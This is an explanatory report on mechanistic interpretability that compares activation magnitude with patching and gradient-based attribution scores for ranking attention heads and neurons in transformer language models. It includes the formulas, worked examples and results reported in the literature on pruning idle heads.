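# Activation size as a baseline for ranking attention heads and neurons

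## How a model's heads and neurons are ranked by importance

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. With language models, much of this work begins with localisation, which means picking a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and looking for the parts of the model that produce it. The models are too large to inspect part by part, so researchers score every part for importance and study the highest-scoring ones. Most scores estimate how much the model's output would change if the part behaved differently. A much simpler score is the size of the part's output while the model processes a text. It takes almost no computation, which makes it a natural baseline for more elaborate scores.

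Researchers most often rank attention heads and single neurons, which this report calls components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads and about 36,000 neurons. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons.

### What a head or a neuron adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The input then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. Each block computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector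 and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split it into the vectors that individual components added on a given input. Each vector is that component's contribution on that input.

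An attention head carries information from one token position to another. To produce its output at position i, it multiplies the stream xⱼ at each position j up to i by a matrix W_V, which gives a value vector uⱼ. It adds up the value vectors with attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are never negative and sum to one, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O:

uⱼ = W_V xⱼ

hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ uⱼ

The vector hᵢ is the head's contribution. Software usually joins the results of all heads in a layer and applies one large output matrix to them. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as applying a separate block of the matrix to each head's result and adding up the outputs, so each head has its own contribution.

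An MLP neuron works at a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed input vector k and passes the result through a nonlinear function f, which gives one number, the activation m = f(x·k). The neuron's contribution is m times a fixed output vector v. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the whole layer this way:

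MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Only m depends on the input, so a neuron always changes the residual stream along the same line. The magnitude of m determines the size of the change, and a negative m reverses its direction.

GPT-2 has neurons of this plain kind. Llama and Google's Gemma models use a gated form, in which the activation is the product of two terms, σ(x·g) and (x·k), where g is a second input vector and σ is a smooth nonlinear function (*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, 2026). The contribution is still m times v. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the vector that enters the MLP's last matrix. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any coordinate of any internal vector. The choice can greatly change the number of units needed to reproduce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse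 in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred times fewer units for one behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B when they used the activations m instead of coordinates of the MLP's summed output.

### Ablation and activation patching

The most direct way to test whether a component matters is to change its output and measure how the model's output changes. Ablation replaces the component's output with a fixed value, such as zero or the component's average output over a set of other prompts. The researcher then compares a metric, commonly the logit difference, before and after the replacement. For the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", the logit difference would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The choice of replacement value can change which components look important.

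Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the components' outputs are stored. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's output with the stored one. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Dividing the increase by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a score where 0 means the patch recovered none of the gap and 1 means it recovered all of it.

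Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, inserting corrupted outputs into the clean run. According to Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, restoring a clean output tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the answer needs it. Either way, the result applies to a particular pair of prompts. Some components may encode only that the sentence calls for a city name. Their output is the same on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

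Both procedures need a new forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output, for every component on every prompt. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for the neurons in a large model, especially when a researcher wants to know at which token position a neuron matters. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind model. Testing every combination would still measure each component only on its own, and components can interact. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete causal account of n components would take an intervention on every subset of them, or 2ⁿ forward passes.

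### Estimating the effects with gradients

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one calculation. The gradient of the metric L with respect to an activation is the rate at which L changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass, the same calculation that drives training, yields this rate for every activation in the model at once. The estimate is the change in activation times the gradient:

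estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's output on the prompt under study and a′ is its output on the other prompt. Computing the outputs takes two forward passes and computing the gradients takes one backward pass, however many components there are. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward one. That makes it about 30,000 times faster. When there is no second prompt, researchers can set a′ to zero, and the size of the estimate is then |a · ∂L/∂a|, activation times gradient.

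The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between a and a′, but the change is often nonlinear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the leading error as ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. They trace most of this error to curvature in the layers after the component. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways an important component can score near zero. First, an attention weight may be close to 0 or 1, where the slope is nearly zero even though a large enough change would move the weight. Second, a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so that a small error in either one outweighs the net effect.

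Attribution patching approximates activation patching better for some kinds of component than for others. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the two methods on every head in Llama-3.1-70B and reports a correlation of 0.983, with 95 per cent overlap between their top twenty heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the order is much less reliable further down the list, where effects are small. The approximation can be far worse for MLP blocks. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested attribution patching on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two methods was 0.006.

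Two refinements address the problem. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points on the way from a′ to a, so that a flat spot at one end no longer decides the score:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂L/∂a over s points between a′ and a)

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses five points and blends the token vectors of the two prompts, which in theory takes five times as long as attribution patching. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses ten points and blends the activations themselves. This version cannot handle a component and the ones downstream of it in the same pass, so the compute it needs also grows with the model's depth. For models of eight billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang put the compute for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task.

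Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps to two forward passes and one backward pass and changes what happens in the backward one. It multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient ρ instead of the gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions. To compute it, RelP holds the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the nonlinear factor in each neuron constant at their values on the prompt. The signal then travels back through a network that is much closer to linear. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.956 on the GPT-2 Large MLP outputs where attribution patching had failed.

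### Scoring by size alone

All of these methods require a choice of metric before they can begin: which token, and usually against which alternative. The magnitude score does without one. It is the length of the component's contribution:

neuron: |m| · ‖v‖

head: ‖hᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of v depends only on the model's weights, so researchers need to compute it only once. The activation m and the vector hᵢ are computed in any forward pass, so a single pass is enough to score every component, with no gradient, target output or contrasting prompt. Over a whole dataset, researchers can average the scores across prompts and positions. Geva and colleagues used the neuron formula to pick out the ten dominant neurons in each layer.

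A cruder version for neurons uses |m| alone, which can give a different order. A neuron with activation 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 has a contribution of length 1. A neuron with activation 0.5 and an output vector of length 4 has a contribution of length 2. The first neuron ranks higher by activation but lower by contribution.

| Score | Passes for one prompt or prompt pair | Needs an output metric? | Needs a contrasting prompt? |
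|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 forward | No | No |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Usually; zero can stand in |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Usually; zero can stand in |
| Integrated gradients | At least 1 forward and 1 backward per point | Yes | Usually; zero can stand in |
| Activation patching | 1 forward per component, plus the clean and corrupted runs | Yes | Yes |

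The magnitude score measures the size of a component's contribution but not its direction. After "The keys on the cabinet", a researcher might want to know which components favour "are" over "is", or which favour a verb over a comma. Attribution scores will differ between these two questions, but magnitude scores will be the same. A large contribution may also point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons mainly erase what earlier components had written, and such a component could score high without adding any information. Whether components with larger contributions still get higher attribution scores depends on how much the gradients vary between components.

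### Testing a ranking

Some researchers use a quickly computed ranking only as a screen. Kramár and colleagues work down the list from the top and check each component with real activation patching. This catches components that were ranked too high but will not recover important ones ranked near the bottom, so in a screen, underrating an important component is a worse mistake than overrating an unimportant one.

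To compare rankings with one another, researchers usually test the top k components as a set. They can keep those k, ablate or patch everything else, and see whether the behaviour survives. Or they can ablate the top k and see whether it breaks down. The set they keep is a circuit, and its faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that it preserves:

faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing))

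L(nothing) is the metric when every component is ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the discarded components pushed the model's output away from the answer.

The result depends on k, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it, and takes the area under the resulting curve. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants in a contest built on the benchmark could upload just an importance score for each component. The format is the same however the scores are computed, so activation magnitudes can be evaluated in the same way as gradients.

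Mueller and colleagues also test circuits built from random scores. Random scores and magnitude scores are both baselines in the everyday sense, simple methods that a better one ought to beat. The literature also uses "baseline" for a value that a method compares an activation with or puts in its place. Hanna and colleagues use the word for the contrasting prompt in integrated gradients, and Arora, Wu and colleagues speak of a "zero baseline" when they set a′ to zero. "Reference value" is a less confusing name for this second sense.

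Patching measures the effect of changing one component at a time, and its approximations estimate that effect, which can differ from the effect of keeping or removing a whole set. Choosing components by a score that closely matches patching can therefore still produce a mediocre set. Mueller and colleagues found that even exact patching of each connection between components did not always give the best circuits, though they suspect this is partly because it took so much compute that they had to use fewer examples.

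In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by activation times gradient, with the log-probability of the model's top prediction as the metric. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each of ten million prompts, then searched for groups of neurons that often appeared together. One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an".

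Setting those six neurons to zero changed the model's predictions drastically. The median KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was 4.99, whereas zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing any one of the six alone did almost no damage, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would probably have missed the group.

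For the opposite test, the researchers kept the group and four other neurons and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 in the six layers. The median divergence was just 0.053. The four others are always-on components, meaning that they rank among the top five in their layer on more than 20 per cent of all prompts, whatever the text is about. When the researchers kept only those four, the median divergence was 3.15, so the four could not have preserved the predictions by themselves.

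## Why the size of an output can predict its attribution score

### Size, gradient and angle

An attribution score is a product, and the size of a component's output is one of its factors. Let c be a component's contribution on the prompt under study and c′ its contribution on the other prompt, so that the change is Δc = c′ − c. Let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream at the point where the component adds its output. The attribution score is the dot product of g and Δc, which equals their two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between them:

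attribution = g · Δc = ‖g‖ ‖Δc‖ cos θ

The gradient points in the direction that increases the metric fastest. The cosine between the gradient and Δc is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

If the reference value is zero, Δc is −c, and its length is the magnitude score. If the reference value is the component's usual output, or its output on a contrasting prompt, the length of Δc is a deviation score, which can rank components differently from the magnitude score.

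At a given position, all the heads in one layer add their outputs to the same vector. A small change to that vector has the same effect on the metric whichever head it comes from, so the heads share the same gradient g. Since ‖g‖ multiplies all their scores equally, their order depends only on the size of each head's output and its angle to g. The gradient is different at other positions and in other layers.

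The neurons in an MLP layer also share g. A neuron's output vector v is fixed, so its score splits further:

|attribution| = |m′ − m| · ‖v‖ · ‖g‖ · |cos θ|

The activation affects the size and sign of the score, while the weights and the gradient determine |cos θ|. Each simple score for neurons keeps only some of these factors. For example, *NEAT* (2025) includes |m|, ‖v‖ and |m|·‖v‖ among its baselines.

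Researchers often record a head's output before the output matrix W_O is applied, as Zhang and Wang do. This doesn't affect the attribution score, because W_O is linear and the dot product is the same before and after it. But W_O changes the vector's length, so a magnitude score taken before it can rank heads differently from one taken after it. The ‖Δc‖ in the formula is the magnitude after W_O.

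### What a small or large output implies

A cosine is never greater than 1 or less than −1, which puts a ceiling on the score:

|attribution| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δc‖

If the change in a component's output, Δc, is small, its first-order effect must also be small unless the gradient is very large. A large Δc can still have no first-order effect, because the cosine between Δc and the gradient may be zero. The same asymmetry holds for effects measured by activation patching. If Δc is zero, patching replaces the component's output with an identical one, so the model's output stays the same. If Δc is small, the leading error in the attribution score is even smaller, because it shrinks with the square of Δc's size.

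Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to find the neurons behind 46 tasks in six models. One task was choosing "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the choice of verb, and only the gradient shows whether a change in activation affects it.

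Size should therefore be more reliable for finding idle components than for finding the ones a task depends on. Researchers have zeroed heads with small outputs to test whether those heads are idle.

A small example shows how the two rankings can disagree. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, the gradient is g = (1, 0) and the reference value is zero. Three heads in one layer make these contributions:

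| Head | Contribution | Size | \|cos θ\| | \|Attribution\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| B | (0, 6) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The heads rank B, A, C by size and A, C, B by attribution. If the metric is linear, the three heads together raise it by 5. Keeping the two largest heads, A and B, preserves 3 of those 5, a faithfulness of 0.6, while keeping the two with the highest attribution, A and C, preserves all 5.

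Now suppose a different metric has the gradient (0, 1). The attribution scores of A, B and C become 4, 6 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as their sizes do. So on the same prompt, a size ranking can match the attribution ranking for one metric and be badly wrong for another.

### If directions were random

How well size predicts attribution depends on how much sizes vary compared with angles. This is easiest to work out with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

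log |attribution| = log ‖g‖ + log ‖Δc‖ + log |cos θ|

Assume that the components share a gradient and that each Δc points in a random direction, independent of its size. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a fixed vector and a random one very nearly follows a bell curve centred on zero. The natural logarithm of its absolute value then has a standard deviation of π/√8, or about 1.11, however many dimensions there are. If s is the standard deviation of log size, the correlation between log size and log attribution is:

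correlation = s / √(s² + 1.11²)

The table gives the result for three values of s. The second and fourth columns also assume that log size follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of log size | About two thirds of components are within this factor of the typical size | Correlation | Pairs that both scores put in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 76% |
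| 2 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 85% |

Size predicts attribution well when some components are tens of times larger than others, even though it contains no information about direction. When the components are all of similar size, ranking them by size is only slightly better than chance, which would order 50 per cent of pairs correctly.

Under these assumptions, the worst mistakes of a size ranking are to rank large components highly when they have almost no effect. This is because about one component in twenty has a cosine less than a tenth of the median, while almost none has a cosine more than ten times the median.

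Directions in a trained model are not random, and the components whose outputs align unusually well with the gradient are likely to be the ones researchers most want to find. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the average absolute cosine between random vectors is about 0.03, so a component whose output lines up perfectly with the gradient has the same attribution score as a typical randomly oriented one about 35 times its size. If a task relies on a few small, well-aligned heads, a size ranking will probably miss them.

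The gradient norm ‖g‖ varies between layers, so ranking components from different layers together adds this variation to their scores. If gradient size is unrelated to output size, this somewhat lowers the correlation between output size and attribution score. The correlation falls further if gradients tend to be small where outputs are large, because the two factors then partly cancel.

### Averaging over prompts

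Researchers usually rank components by combining scores from dozens or hundreds of prompts, and how they combine the scores affects how closely size and attribution agree.

A researcher can average attribution scores across prompts with or without their signs. If a head raises the metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average score is 0 with signs and 2 without. Output sizes are never negative, so they cannot cancel when averaged. The average size of a head's output therefore resembles the unsigned average more than the signed one.

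Methods differ in whether they keep the sign of each score. Han and colleagues sum signed scores over all the examples of a task, then consider only neurons with a positive total, which support the correct answer. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a paper about removing unneeded heads, describes an importance score that averages the absolute value of attention weight times gradient.

Averaging absolute attribution scores across prompts can produce a high correlation with size almost by itself. In the random-direction case with a standard deviation of 0.3, size and attribution correlate at only 0.26 on one prompt. If each component keeps its size but points in a new random direction on each of 50 prompts, the signed average still correlates with size at 0.26, while the absolute average correlates with it at about 0.94. This happens because the average absolute cosine over 50 random directions is nearly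 the same for every component, which leaves size as the only real difference between them.

The effect should be weaker in a trained model. A neuron's output vector never changes, and the gradients on similar prompts probably resemble one another, so the angle between the vector and the gradient will vary little across those prompts. Even so, a strong correlation between average size and average absolute attribution is poor evidence that size and attribution agree on any single prompt.

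### Errors in the attribution score

So far the attribution score has served as the standard, but it is itself an estimate, so size can also match it in a test because of its errors. If the test measures agreement with activation patching, those errors can lower the attribution score's result to that of the magnitude score. The two rankings may then be very different, because the scores make different mistakes. Comparing the rankings directly would show whether the scores tie because they rank components similarly or because different mistakes leave them equally accurate.

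Zhang and Wang measured how well attribution patching reproduces activation patching's ranking of heads. They averaged absolute scores over prompts and computed Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M, a small research model, on indirect object identification to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, which means about 68 and 86 per cent of pairs were in the same order. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, τ was 0.41 on indirect object identification. A ranking by activation size would match attribution patching on the Pythia task if it put just over two thirds of the pairs in the same order as activation patching.

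Attribution patching does better at identifying the most important heads, at least when results are averaged across prompts. For Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, it found all of the top five heads from the averaged results, but only 47 per cent of the top five when prompts were scored individually.

The errors are also largest for the heads that matter most. In Pythia-410M on factual recall, the median error over all heads was 4.1 per cent of the head's effect. For the five heads with the largest measured effects, the average error was 69 per cent of the range of effects.

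In GPT-2 small, L4H11, a head that detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest measured effect on indirect object identification, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit made of the 20 highest-ranked heads would have left it out. Zhang and Wang then added the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass. This raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th. The top 20 then matched those from activation patching exactly, up from 95 per cent overlap.

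Zhang and Wang think attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large outputs, and that L4H11 is a typical case. This fits the mathematics, since the second-order term grows with the square of the change. A size ranking might therefore compete with attribution patching, because it places every large head near the top, including those that attribution patching underestimates. But it also ranks large heads highly even if they do nothing for the task.

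Averaging doesn't necessarily remove these errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in one GPT-2 example. They also found that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt with the same sign, so they could measure the errors on a few prompts and subtract them on others. On factual completion, this correction cut the error in heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models. But on indirect object identification in one of those models, it raised the error by 52 per cent.

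Some researchers prefer size partly because gradients can be noisy and unstable. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) gives this as one reason for ranking neurons by |m|·‖v‖. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a more common solution is to use gradients only to select candidates for causal tests.

Errors in attribution are a less likely explanation of a tie for neurons. Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35 per cent in Pythia-410M when they patched the input to a neuron's nonlinear function, but only 4.3 per cent when they patched its output, the activation m. Most neuron rankings use m. Zhang and colleagues used 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each. They checked mainly the neurons with the highest attribution scores and still recovered nearly all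 of the ten with the largest effects, so attribution patching had rarely ranked an important neuron far down the list.

### Components that can replace one another

Components that can replace one another may look unimportant when ablated one at a time, as the six neurons for words beginning with a vowel did. Gradients can miss such components too. Output size avoids this problem because a component's output is just as large whether or not another could replace it.

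Ye (2026, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*) studied a related mismatch in small transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had four layers, with four heads and one MLP block per layer. Ye scored these 20 parts by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, then ablated them one at a time and tested the model on lists longer than those in training.

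Ye's score differs from activation times gradient. At a single position, the gradient for a head's output matrix has size ‖g‖ times the length of the vector entering the matrix. This product combines gradient size with activation size and leaves out the angle, much like the upper bound on attribution. The resemblance is only approximate because Ye's score also includes the value matrix and averages over batches.

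The average rank correlation between gradient size and the effect of mean ablation was 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, where one of the ten training runs had a correlation of −0.18. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34. On sorting, gradient size overrated many heads in the second layer and underrated many in the fourth, and average gradient size fell from 0.172 to 0.052 between those layers. A head's position in the network apparently had a large influence on its rank. These results come from tiny models on artificial tasks, and Ye leaves open whether pretrained language models show the same pattern.

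The parts that the gradient ranking seemed to overrate mattered more than single ablations indicated. On sorting, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that ratio divides the joint loss by the average loss from one part. Dividing by the sum of the individual losses would give a smaller ratio. Even so, some of the gradient ranking's apparent error came from testing parts one at a time.

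*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar redundancy inside individual heads, called attention self-repair. The softmax function computes a head's attention weights from raw scores, one for each position. Because the weights sum to one, lowering one score raises the weights on the other positions.

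Suppose the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position and the output is still 1. Only removing both scores shifts the weight to the third position and brings the output down to 0. The gradient has the same blind spot. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and γⱼ is the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight, the gradient for the raw score aⱼ is:

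∂L/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (γⱼ − γₖ)

When the positions that receive most of the attention have the same γ, the differences in the sum are either zero or carry almost no weight, so the gradient is nearly zero. Earlier components that help determine where the head attends then receive too little credit. Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential attention weights and found them in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

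Other interactions distort gradients too. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, so removing one component's contribution amplifies the others, which masks part of the removal's effect. Products cause the opposite error. If a query of 12 and a key of 15 both depend on the same input, setting that input to zero removes their whole product, 180. Gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key.

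Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to correct for these interactions. In the backward pass, GIM flattens the attention weights, holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradient at each product. They tested it on the MIB benchmark by ranking connections between components. On the version of the benchmark's score that uses signed rankings, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best form of integrated gradients with results on every task and 0.93 for attribution patching. On the version that uses absolute values, GIM was about level with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from separating helpful connections from harmful ones, which a magnitude score cannot do.

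Zhang and Wang got the opposite result when they tested GIM on individual heads. For the five heads with the largest measured effects, GIM's errors were significantly larger than those of attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two findings are compatible because GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts at once, while activation patching changes one head at a time. A magnitude score estimates neither effect, but it ranks every component with a large output highly, even when several are redundant. This is more likely to help in a test that removes whole sets of components than in one that removes them one at a time.

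## Ranking attention heads by the size of their output

Researchers who rank heads by output size usually want to find heads they can remove, to reduce the compute a model needs or to learn how many heads it uses on a given text. So they care most about the bottom of the ranking, where size should be most reliable.

### Computing the score

Let zᵢ be a head's weighted sum of value vectors at position i, before the output matrix W_O:

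zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ uⱼ

The length of zᵢ, its L2 norm, gives one number per position. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, turn these numbers into a score for the head either by averaging them over all N positions or by taking only the last one:

average norm = (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … + ‖z_N‖) / N

last-token norm = ‖z_N‖

The last-token norm is included because the model's answer on a multiple-choice test is its prediction at the last position. This norm misses heads that affect the answer indirectly, by writing information at an earlier position that a later head reads.

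Either score can then be divided by its average over all heads in the same layer. Suppose a head's outputs at three successive positions have lengths 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its average norm is 0.4 and its last-token norm is 0.6. If the average norms of all heads in the layer have a mean of 2, the head's layer-normalised average norm is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

Dividing by the layer average matters because typical lengths differ greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, according to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a value vector of length 1 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last. A single cut-off on raw norms would therefore select mostly heads from layers where all outputs are short. The division puts the layers on a common scale and leaves the order within each layer unchanged. But it also hides real differences between layers. If every head in a layer has a small output, the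 layer average is small too, and none of the heads stands out.

W_O can still change the ranking of heads within a layer. If two heads have outputs of length 1, and W_O doubles one and halves the other, their contributions have lengths 2 and 0.5. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure head outputs before W_O, arguing that W_O mixes the heads and can make their outputs cancel. But cancellation between two heads doesn't change the length of either one's contribution, so this is a weak reason to leave W_O out.

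The vector has to belong to a single head, wherever a researcher measures it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy coding mistake, which is to zero the coordinates of the attention block's combined output that seem to correspond to one head. W_O has already mixed the heads, so each coordinate contains something from every head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of zeroing each head before W_O, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. A norm computed from the same coordinates would be wrong for the same reason.

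### Why attention weights can mislead

Attention weights may not offer a simpler way to find idle heads. A head's weights must sum to one, so even an idle head has to attend to something. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. A token that attracts attention in this way is called an attention sink.

A head that attends almost entirely to a sink may write almost nothing, because the sink's value vector is often close to zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains this with the triangle inequality:

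‖zᵢ‖ ≤ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖uⱼ‖

Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other value vectors have length at most 1. The output's length is then at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. If the first token's value vector had length 1 instead, the same attention weights would give an output at least 0.9 long. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink is typically three to ten times shorter than others in the same head.

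Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish heads that use a sink to stay silent from heads that use it to broadcast, meaning that they copy the same information from one token to many positions. They show that a silent head with a strong sink must have a short value vector there. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then:

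‖u_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, V = 1 and δ = 0.1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.16.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of head in DINOv2-G, an image model. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while a second group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length. Setting the short value vectors to zero in pretrained image models hardly changed the final representations, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did change them. The two kinds look alike in a plot of attention weights but differ in output size. For language models, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output.

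First-token attention also misses other kinds of heads with small outputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show one head that splits its attention between two sinks and another whose sink is the second token. A head that spreads its attention evenly over many tokens can also have a small output, because value vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

### Zeroing the heads with the smallest outputs

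Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested which measure best identifies idle heads. They started with six scores:

- average attention to the first token
- how concentrated the attention weights are, measured by entropy
- length of the first token's value vector
- average length of all value vectors
- last-token norm
- average norm

Each score also had a layer-normalised version, which makes 12 scores in all. The 14 models came from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

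The main test was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each score, the researchers chose seven cut-offs intended to remove between 0 and 30 per cent of heads. As the models answered the questions, the researchers zeroed the output of every head whose score fell on the idle side of the cut-off. They selected heads separately for each input, so a head could be idle on one question and active on the next. They also zeroed heads at random for comparison.

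The layer-normalised average norm did best. On eight of the 14 models, the researchers could zero more heads with it than with any other score while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. When they ranked the scores by average accuracy over the whole range of cut-offs, it came first on eight models and in the top three on 13. First-token attention came first on two.

On average, the researchers could zero 12.2 per cent of heads within the 1 per cent limit, compared with 4.6 per cent using first-token attention. The first figure takes the best of the 11 other scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results, so a researcher who had to pick one score in advance would probably do slightly worse. The same tests on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, gave higher figures but a less consistent winner:

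| Benchmark | Heads zeroed using first-token attention | Heads zeroed using the best other score | Models on which the layer-normalised average norm was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% | 8 of 14 |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% | 5 of 14 |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% | 7 of 14 |

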